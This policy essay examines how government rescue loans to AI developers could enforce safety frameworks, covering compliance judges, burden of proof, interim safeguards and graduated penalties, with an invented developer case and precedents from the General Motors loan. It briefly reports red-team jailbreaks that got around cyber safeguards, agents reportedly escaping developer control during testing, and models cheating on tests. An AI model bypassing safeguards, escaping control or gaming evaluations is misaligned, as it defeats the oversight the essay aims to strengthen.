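A certificate from the developer is cheap and quick to produce, and the government should require one for every important model. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so the officer who signs would have a strong reason to be careful. But if the threshold is vague, a certificate that a model is "below the threshold" is nearly impossible to prove false. The officer should instead certify facts, such as which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, with what results, and how it interpreted the threshold.

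OpenAI's internal process cannot replace an outside judge. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. But OpenAI writes only that the Safety Advisory Group and the OpenAI Foundation's board committee "may" review and oversee the conclusions.

Government evaluators can be very good. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours manually trying to get around OpenAI's cyber safeguards. It found a single message that, with up to 200 attempts per request, obtained answers to about 78% of a set of prohibited requests. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours on a similar exercise and found six methods that worked on every example. The two exercises are only loosely comparable because they used different models and rules.

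The independence of a compliance judge inside the government is the harder question, since a government that rescues a developer has financial and political interests in its success. The government may also use its influence when no threshold has been set. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Officials were apparently worried about cyberattacks, but also about whether Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve the government. Transformer notes that the White House had no specific legal power to block the model and no concrete threshold for doing so. A compliance judge inside the government would therefore need a written mandate limited to safety.

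Officials also need access to a developer's records, and they can't always get it quickly through legal powers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September while investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A rescue agreement can avoid much of this argument by listing the records the developer must hand over and setting a deadline in days.

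Private auditors would be most useful for checking procedure. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examine how an outside party could assess whether a developer follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The disadvantages are cost, possible damage to the company's reputation and the risk that secrets leak. They think practices from other industries could partly prevent these problems.

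The paper sets out options for who should do the review, what information they should see, how they should assess compliance, what they should publish, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when the review should happen. It suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each question. A drafter could use the questions as a checklist, because an agreement that only calls for a "compliance review" leaves all six unanswered.

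The paper analyzes options rather than completed reviews, so it can't show how well such reviews work. An auditor checking compliance can confirm that OpenAI ran its tests and that the Safety Advisory Group met, but ruling on whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker requires someone who understands attacks.

An expert panel is the natural choice to decide whether a loosely defined threshold has been crossed, and OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to use one. Their contract gave Microsoft rights that would change when OpenAI developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Originally, OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached, which would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to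 verify any declaration. They did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

There is no public record of the panel ever making a decision. In April 2026 the companies renegotiated and replaced the vague threshold with a date, so OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 whatever progress its technology makes. A rescue agreement can sometimes do the same, for instance by requiring stronger protection for model weights by a certain day, regardless of test results. A date wouldn't work for a duty to halt development, which makes sense only if the model is dangerous.

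A court or arbitrator would be the most independent judge, and a court can punish a company that hides evidence. But California took four months after the Hugging Face attack to file its complaint, and a full trial could easily take another two years. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times. Courts are better suited to hearing an appeal after someone else has made a quick decision.

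The best arrangement is probably for the developer to certify the facts, evaluators working inside the company to check them, and a small panel to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Either side can then challenge the decision in arbitration or court, but has to obey it in the meantime. The developer should pay the panel's costs into an account it doesn't control, so that it can't stop paying after an unwelcome decision.

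### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

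OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Because no contract required employee-level access, nobody could make OpenAI provide it.

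A separate METR study, which Anthropic began arranging before the September pledge, gives some idea of what close access can achieve. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR interviewed staff and received about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. The data included results for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that, judging from public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a jump with Mythos. A compliance judge who saw only released models might therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

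The study also has a serious limitation, which METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

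McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep details from the public, but not from a compliance judge. The rescue agreement should give the judge access to the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality and forbid the developer from redacting the judge's conclusion.

METR is more independent than most evaluators. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. It also needs their cooperation to keep working, which could make it reluctant to offend them. The agreement can reduce that pressure by guaranteeing METR access to the developer's models for as long as the rescue lasts. Having more than one qualified evaluator would also help, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and may not have enough staff to judge every dispute.

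### Agreeing on the test first

The two sides should agree on a test protocol before anyone knows the results. It should specify the model version, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, the time and computing power for each, and how to score cheating, refusals and technical faults. For a dangerous capability, the sensible rule is to report results with and without the attempts in which the model cheated, and to use the higher figure if the same trick could work outside the test.

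A single testing protocol would become obsolete over a five-year loan, so the agreement should require a new one for each major model, perhaps 30 days before testing begins. If the parties can't agree on it, the panel should choose between their drafts. The panel should also be able to order extra tests later, because a model may turn out to have abilities that nobody thought to test for.

The protocol should specify what each result would mean. OpenAI's approach to cyber capability is a useful example. OpenAI used three sets of tests and treated passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability. When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three, OpenAI could no longer rule out "High" capability, so it applied the corresponding safeguards.

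### Who has to prove what

A rescue agreement could turn that practice into a rule. Once a model passes the agreed warning tests, it would count as having crossed the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the data and can run more experiments. It also removes the developer's incentive to leave its tests undeveloped, because it would have to prove its model safe.

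Such a presumption would cause more false alarms, in which the developer has to protect or hold back a harmless model. The opposite rule would cause more misses, in which a dangerous model goes ahead without safeguards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge assesses 100 models, 20 of which have crossed a threshold. If the government has the burden of proof, the judge recognises 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the developer has the burden, the judge recognises 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 25% of the others.

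| Who has the burden of proof | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Developer | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Moving the burden to the developer prevents seven misses and causes 16 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm (16/7). If only four of the 100 models were dangerous, the same change would prevent 1.4 misses on average and cause 19.2 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 14 times as harmful.

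The same reasoning gives a standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when:

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a crossing and wrongly declaring one are equally harmful, the judge should act when the probability of a crossing is above 50%, which is the usual standard in civil cases. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the judge should act when the probability is above 10%. The agreement could therefore require the developer to show that a crossing is "unlikely" or "very unlikely", depending on the threshold. Nobody can calculate this probability precisely for a new model, but if the agreement doesn't set a standard, the judge will probably apply the 50% rule.

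The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer has to do in response. Extra monitoring is a modest burden, even if it requires 20% more computing. Halting development for months could cost billions of dollars and let less careful rivals move ahead. A strong presumption that the threshold has been crossed is therefore easy to justify for monitoring, security and limits on release. It is harder to justify for a halt, although the thresholds that require one also involve the worst possible harm. One compromise is to apply the less burdensome safeguards as soon as the warning tests are positive and give the panel a few weeks to decide on a halt.

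A presumption that a model has crossed the threshold can also become useless if every new model triggers the warning tests, as has nearly happened with quick tests of biological knowledge. It would then apply to models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The developer should be able to rebut it with slower and better evidence, such as a laboratory study with volunteers. If it can't, it should accept that the model has crossed the threshold and concentrate on proving that its safeguards work.

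### Reading vague wording

The burden of proof settles doubts about facts, but a separate rule is needed for doubts about what the framework means, such as a clause that applies the stricter reading wherever the text is ambiguous. This is fair to the developer, which wrote the framework and could have made it clearer.

This rule would have favoured The Midas Project in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. Both readings were reasonable and OpenAI had written the text, so the stricter reading would have applied. The panel would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. OpenAI said it monitored all internal Codex use with a large-scale system, which suggests that the use was also large-scale.

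The rule should apply only if the stricter reading is reasonable. Otherwise, a critic could use a trivial drafting error to demand a halt. It should not apply to minimum requirements, because the government writes those and should not gain from its own vagueness. It also should not punish a developer for an honest mistake. A first ruling on an unclear phrase could tell the developer what to do from then on, and the developer would be in default only if it disobeyed the ruling or hid relevant facts.

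Developers also need a way to find out in advance how the panel will interpret a threshold. OpenAI explained what it had meant in the same report that announced the release, when the explanation could only serve as a defence. Under a rescue agreement, the developer could send the panel its proposed interpretation at least ten working days before relying on it. The panel's answer would bind both sides, and a later explanation from the developer would not count. Publishing the answers would create precedents that gradually made the text less vague.

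This could encourage developers to write new frameworks that are clear but commit them to very little. Approval clauses and minimum requirements can deal with that better than any rule of interpretation.

### Safeguards and deadlines during a dispute

Without an interim rule, a developer could release a model, contest the threshold for six months and lose only after the model was obsolete. The agreement should require the disputed safeguards as soon as the government or an embedded evaluator files a reasoned objection. If the model isn't yet public, the developer should delay its release until the dispute is settled. If it is already in use, the developer should stop adding customers and new abilities, restrict the dangerous uses and increase monitoring. An objection alone would rarely justify withdrawing the whole product immediately.

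OpenAI's own framework supports acting before a dispute over a threshold is resolved. In it, the company promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding whether it has. Those safeguards may not be ready when a dispute begins, so the agreement should state which ones must operate until it is resolved.

To discourage careless objections, the panel should be able to dismiss weak ones within three working days. It could also order the government to pay some of the developer's costs if officials had no reasonable basis for objecting. The government shouldn't have to compensate the developer for every lost sale, because officials would then be afraid to object at all.

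British construction law offers a tested model for the main ruling. Since 1998, a party to most construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who must normally decide within 28 days. The losing side must comply at once but can later ask a court or arbitrator to decide the dispute again. The system accepts some wrong decisions because a building project can't stop for two years while lawyers argue, and neither can AI development. The 28-day limit is also close to the 25 days OpenAI took to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra.

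If the panel misses its deadline, the interim safeguards should continue, because otherwise a developer could gain by overwhelming the panel with documents. But the panel shouldn't be able to block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. After a second missed deadline, a substitute judge named in the agreement could take over and decide within 14 days. The parties should appoint both when they sign the agreement. If they waited for the first dispute, whichever side benefited from delay could spend weeks objecting to candidates.

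## Three events under each design, and the remedies

An invented rescue makes the three designs easier to compare. Everything about the company below is made up, including its name, the dates and the test results.

Larkfield, a large AI developer in California, runs out of money early in 2027. On March 1 the federal government agrees to lend it $20 billion for five years, in five instalments of $4 billion, one at signing and one every six months until March 2029. Version 4 of Larkfield's safety framework has capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also commits Larkfield to pausing training if a model crosses a threshold before the security required for its weights is ready. The compliance judge is a panel of three experts with 28 days to decide a dispute, and the disputed safeguards apply in the meantime.

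### Three model clauses

Clause A is a fixed-version clause:

> Larkfield shall perform the commitments listed in Schedule 1, which come from the attached version 4 of its framework. Later changes to the framework do not alter these commitments. Larkfield may do more than Schedule 1 requires.

Clause B is an approval clause:

> Larkfield shall follow its framework, starting with version 4. A change that weakens, removes or relocates a commitment takes effect only if the Government consents in writing. The Government shall answer within 30 days and may extend that period once by 30 days. If it does not answer in time, it is taken to have refused. Any other change takes effect ten working days after Larkfield gives notice, unless the Government objects that the change weakens a commitment.

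Clause C sets minimum requirements:

> Whatever its framework says, Larkfield shall:
> (a) test each model for the capabilities in Annex 1 before release and every six months afterwards;
> (b) release no model that has crossed an Annex 1 threshold until the safeguards in Annex 2 are working;
> (c) if an employee learns of any other capability that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, report it within three days, propose safeguards within 14 days, and neither release the model nor add customers until the panel accepts the safeguards.

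### Nine cases

On October 4, 2027, Larkfield deletes its promise to pause. Its next model has just crossed the cyberattack threshold in training, and the stronger security will not be ready until February.

On January 10, 2028, an employee discovers that a model already on sale can run telephone fraud by itself and fools most of the people it calls. Larkfield's framework does not mention fraud.

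On June 5, 2028, a government evaluator objects to the release of a third model. In a trial, 50 volunteers with a basic scientific education used the model to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles weapons work, and 17 succeeded. Another 50 had only internet search, and 11 of them succeeded. Under version 4, a model crosses the threshold if it "significantly" helps such people. Larkfield says this model does not.

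| Event | Clause | What Larkfield must do | By when | Who decides | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the pause | A | Pause training | At once, until February | Nobody needs to, unless Larkfield disputes the threshold | Larkfield presses the government to amend the loan |
| Drops the pause | B | Pause training and apply for consent | Pause at once; answer by November 3, or December 3 if extended | Officials | Officials want the company to recover, and may agree too easily |
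| Drops the pause | C | Publish the new text, as state law requires, and hold back the release | Publish by November 3 | Larkfield | Training continues without adequate security |
| Unnamed danger | A | Nothing | No deadline | Larkfield | The model stays on sale and Larkfield is in full compliance |
| Unnamed danger | B | Nothing | No deadline | Larkfield | The same, and Larkfield has a reason not to add a threshold |
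| Unnamed danger | C | Report, propose safeguards, add no customers | January 13 for the report, January 24 for the proposal | Panel, by February 21 | Larkfield may stop looking for new dangers |
| Disputed threshold | A | Hold back the release | At once, until the ruling | Panel, by July 3 | The same vague word returns with the next model |
| Disputed threshold | B | Hold back the release | At once, until the ruling | Panel, by July 3 | Larkfield may get officials to reword the threshold first |
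| Disputed threshold | C | Hold back the release | At once, until the ruling | Panel, by July 3 | The parties argue about statistics |

### Where the designs part ways

Clauses A and B both keep the pause in force, but Larkfield is losing money and would ask for relief from four months without training under either. Under Clause A, it would need to amend the loan agreement, probably by negotiating with the officials who manage the loan, whose main concern is repayment. Under Clause B, the request would go to officials whose job is to judge the framework. Although Clause A looks stricter, the pause might therefore last longer under Clause B, provided those officials are independent enough to refuse.

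Clause C covers only releases, so Larkfield can go on training. For four months, a model that can carry out cyberattacks is on servers with weaker security than Larkfield's own framework required. The government could have prevented this by adding a line about training, but someone would have had to foresee the need before signing.

Only Clause C requires Larkfield to do anything about the fraud. Clause B may discourage the company from voluntarily adding a fraud threshold to its framework, because it could not later remove the threshold without consent. A cautious lawyer would advise it to deal with the problem informally and leave the framework unchanged. Under Clause A, the company could add a threshold and drop it if it worked badly.

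Clause C is broad, since almost any capable model "could" contribute to $1 billion in losses. Larkfield might report dozens of trivial findings to be safe, or it might tell its staff to stop exploring. The panel would have to narrow the wording in its first few rulings.

The designs differ least on the disputed threshold. In the trial, 34% of the volunteers with the model succeeded, against 22% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

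$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{50}+\frac{0.22\times 0.78}{50}} \approx -0.05 \text{ to } 0.29$$

The model may have raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, or it may not have helped at all. Larkfield takes "significantly" to mean statistically significant, and the evaluator takes it to mean large enough to matter. Both readings are reasonable, but if the agreement applies the stricter one to the developer's own wording, Larkfield loses under Clauses A and B.

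Suppose Annex 1 of Clause C sets the threshold at a rise of ten percentage points. The observed rise is twelve, but the annex doesn't specify whether the panel should use the observed figure or the lower end of the interval. The government wrote the annex, so it can't ask for the stricter reading. The panel could order a larger trial, but it would need about 215 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of twelve points. That could take months, so the annex should specify the size of the trial as well as the threshold.

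Under Clause B, Larkfield might have applied in May to replace "significantly" with "at least doubles the success rate". If officials had agreed, the threshold would have been out of reach before the results came in. The panel should therefore apply the text in force when testing began.

### Why calling in the loan is a weak threat

By June 2028 Larkfield has drawn $12 billion and spent most of it on salaries and computing. Demanding repayment would bankrupt the company. If the government could recover 40% of the loan, it would lose $7.2 billion, before counting lost jobs or damage to other lenders, and officials would be unlikely to accept that loss over a missed test.

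The General Motors loan of December 2008 is a case of a government backing down. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Indicative Summary of Terms for Secured Term Loan Facility* (2008), an official chosen by the president had to certify the company's restructuring plan by March 31, 2009, or at most 30 days later. If he did not, most of the loan would automatically fall due 30 days after the deadline.

On March 30, the government rejected General Motors' plan and concluded that the company "has not satisfied the terms of its loan agreement" (U.S. Treasury, *GM February 17 Plan Viability Determination Summary*, 2009). The two sides then moved the deadline to June 1 (text of the amendment, Law Insider), and the government lent the company about $6 billion more.

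The Treasury would not have recovered much by demanding repayment from General Motors and Chrysler. The Government Accountability Office's *Auto Industry* (2009) explains that the companies had already pledged many of their assets to other creditors, which left little on which the Treasury could have first claim. An AI developer that has borrowed against its data centres would present the same problem.

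Besides the tougher plan, the government later got more reporting on compliance with the loan, under an amendment that General Motors' *Form 8-K* summarises. But the case suggests that an "automatic" penalty may not be more credible, because the parties can always agree to change the date.

### Smaller penalties that governments have used

Governments find it easier to stop paying than to demand money back. After the financial crisis, the Treasury paid mortgage companies to reduce the monthly payments of struggling homeowners. According to HousingWire, it used the bank rescue fund to pay $1,000 for each permanent reduction, and more in later years.

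In June 2011 the government began withholding these payments from Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo (HUD, *Obama Administration Releases May Housing Scorecard*, 2011). Reviewers had found that the banks were poor at calculating borrowers' incomes, which helped determine who qualified. DSNews reported that the payments would resume once a bank fixed its problems, and that the Treasury might reduce them permanently if the bank did not do so in a "reasonable time".

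The government carried out this threat because withholding the money endangered nobody, but the penalty was small. Each bank typically collected about $7 million a month from the programme, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. American Banker's *Treasury Says JPMorgan Must Improve Hamp Performance* reports that the government was withholding JPMorgan's payments for a third consecutive quarter and still only warning of a permanent cut. At the typical rate, nine months of payments would have been about $63 million, little more than a day's profit for JPMorgan that year. A drafter should make the penalty large enough for the company to notice and replace "reasonable time" with a date.

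Wells Fargo objected that the review covered activities at least a year old and ignored later improvements, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). An AI developer could make the same complaint about a finding on a model it had already replaced. The agreement should let the developer recover withheld money by proving that its current practice complies.

The Energy Department's loan to Fisker, an electric car maker, shows what can happen when a lender doesn't notice a breach, although the loan was not a rescue. Fisker missed a production target that the $529 million loan required. The department took four months to realise this and paid out another $32 million in the meantime, according to CBS News' *WH knew electric car maker Fisker was faltering*. The department stopped paying in June 2011. Fisker later went bankrupt. The department lost $139 million on the loan, according to The Hill's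 *Energy Dept. loses $139M in Fisker auto loan default*.

The department cited its decision to stop paying as an example of its "strong safeguards" (quoted in Center for Public Integrity, 2013). That is partly fair, because the loss would have been larger if it had paid the whole loan. But a missed production target is much easier to see than a badly run safety test. Larkfield's government should pay each instalment only after an evaluator has confirmed the company's compliance in writing, so that a missed check delays the payment instead of letting it through.

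### A graduated series

The General Motors loan contained several milder remedies that would suit Larkfield. The loan agreement, published with the U.S. Treasury's *Warrant Agreement* (2008), gave the company ten business days to correct most breaches that did not involve payment, but no time to correct a breach of the limits on executive pay. Under the summary of terms, the interest margin rose from 3 to 8 percentage points during a default. The company also could not draw a new instalment while it was in breach, even if it still had time to correct the problem.

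Blocking a whole instalment would be too severe for Larkfield, since losing $4 billion could bankrupt it almost as surely as a demand for repayment. The series below withholds a tenth of an instalment instead. The figures are suggestions, based on Larkfield's position in June 2028.

| Step | When it applies | Cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cure | Late report or missed test | None, if it corrects the breach within ten working days |
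| Withheld instalment | Breach continues after that | $400 million of the September instalment, which it loses for good after 90 days |
| Higher interest | Breach continues for 30 days, or at once for a barred release | 1 percentage point ($10 million a month), rising to 5 ($50 million a month) after 90 days; 5 from the start for a barred release |
| Fixed payment | False certificate or barred release | $50 million |
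| Court order | Larkfield releases a barred model or is about to | Sales of that model |
| Calling in the loan | Fraud or defiance of a court order | $12 billion |

A serious breach should go straight to the later steps. If Larkfield releases a model that the panel has barred, a ten-day cure period would only let it keep selling the model during that time. Such a release should also put the $400 million at risk immediately.

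Even then, the financial losses might not be enough to deter Larkfield. Suppose that releasing the model three months early would earn it $1.5 billion. It would lose the $400 million, pay $150 million in extra interest and make the fixed payment of $50 million. After these losses, which total $600 million, it would still be $900 million better off. Short of calling in the loan, only the court order removes the incentive to release a valuable model early.

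The General Motors agreement entitled the lender to "specific performance", a court order requiring the company to do what it had promised. Judges have discretion over such orders and usually want evidence of harm that money can't repair. Larkfield can accept in the agreement that a barred release would cause such harm, though a judge wouldn't have to agree. A prior ruling by the panel helps more, because the judge then has to decide only whether Larkfield is disobeying the panel. The agreement should also require ten working days' notice of every release. A court can act within days in an emergency, but an order would come too late if Larkfield had already let the public download the weights.

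American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed payment meant to punish rather than compensate, so the agreement should explain how the parties arrived at $50 million, for example by estimating the cost of emergency testing and monitoring. The payment also raises a practical problem, because Larkfield would be paying the government with money the government had lent it.

Penalties that fall on managers avoid this. General Motors could not pay bonuses to its 25 highest-paid employees without approval, and the government could recover any bonuses paid in breach of the rules. A rescue agreement could freeze senior bonuses whenever a safety breach lasted more than 30 days. Another clause let the government do what General Motors had failed to do and charge the company for it. If Larkfield skipped a test, officials could hire outside testers at its expense, although the testers would need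 access to the model.

After March 2029 the government has no more instalments to withhold, so it could pay $1 billion of the last one into a blocked account and release it when the loan ends in 2032. Larkfield might also try to escape its safety duties by repaying early, as General Motors could have done on two business days' notice. General Motors' summary of terms kept the pay limits in force until the Treasury had also given up its shares and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Larkfield's safety duties could likewise last until the government gives up its holdings, but General Motors had the right to buy back the Treasury's holdings after repayment, so a minimum period is still necessary.

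The threat to call in the loan would be more believable if carrying it out did not close the company. The General Motors agreement gave the government the exclusive right to turn its loan into one that would keep the company running through bankruptcy. With a similar clause, officials could let Larkfield's shareholders lose their money while its security staff stayed at work. The new loan would have to repeat the safety duties.

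### Combining the designs

The General Motors loan already used a combined design for a policy on travel and other expenses. The company had to keep its own policy, but the agreement listed what it had to cover, including conferences, office renovations and holiday parties. The company needed the government's consent for any material amendment. It also had to report material departures from the policy promptly and certify every month that it was complying.

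That clause had no deadline for the government's answer and did not say which amendments were material. It also left unclear whether a stricter policy would need consent. A version for Larkfield could read:

> Larkfield shall meet the minimum requirements in Clause C and, where its framework is stricter, the framework. It may weaken the framework only under Clause B, and never below the minimum requirements. It may strengthen the framework at any time. It may withdraw an entirely new commitment within 12 months of adopting it, on 30 days' notice.

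The last sentence lets Larkfield try out a fraud threshold without having to keep it. That sentence covers only new subjects, because otherwise the company could replace an old commitment with a new one and then withdraw the replacement.

Under this combined clause, Larkfield would have to keep the pause unless officials agreed to drop it, and it would have to report the fraud within three days. In the threshold dispute, the panel would apply both "significantly" and the ten-point test, and Larkfield would need the safeguards if the model had crossed either. The clause adds protection, but it also lets lawyers dispute which text is stricter. Officials who are too willing to approve a weakening could still do so, down to the minimum.

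The staff estimate below is rough. For changes to the framework, it uses the earlier allowance of two days per weakening and a quarter of a day per other change. It assumes one revision as large as Anthropic's rewrite and three small ones, each with three weakenings and seven other changes.

| Work in one year | Assumption | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Four people, full time | 880 |
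| Changes to the framework | One large revision and three small ones | 143 |
| Checking tests | Four releases at 30 days each, ten re-tests at 5 | 170 |
| Reports of new dangers | Twelve at 5 days each | 60 |
| Disputes, including the panel | Two at 85 days each | 170 |
| Annual review of the minimum requirements | One | 60 |
| Confirming compliance before each instalment | Two at 20 days each | 40 |
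| Total | | 1,523 |

At 220 working days a year, that is about seven full-time people. If each cost $400,000 a year, the bill would be $2.8 million, or 0.014% of the loan. Outside audits and computing power for tests would raise the bill, perhaps to many times that amount. The government could require Larkfield to pay, as it required General Motors to cover the Treasury's legal and investigation costs.

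Larkfield's government should also have its evaluators under contract before it pays the first instalment. GAO told the Energy Department to bring in enough engineering expertise to verify what its borrowers were delivering, and the department changed its budgeting so that it would have money for independent engineers.

Delay would cost far more than staff. If each day of delay cost Larkfield $10 million in sales, a 28-day dispute would cost $280 million, a hundred times the yearly staff bill. A second panel would therefore be worth paying for if it cut the wait by even a day or two.
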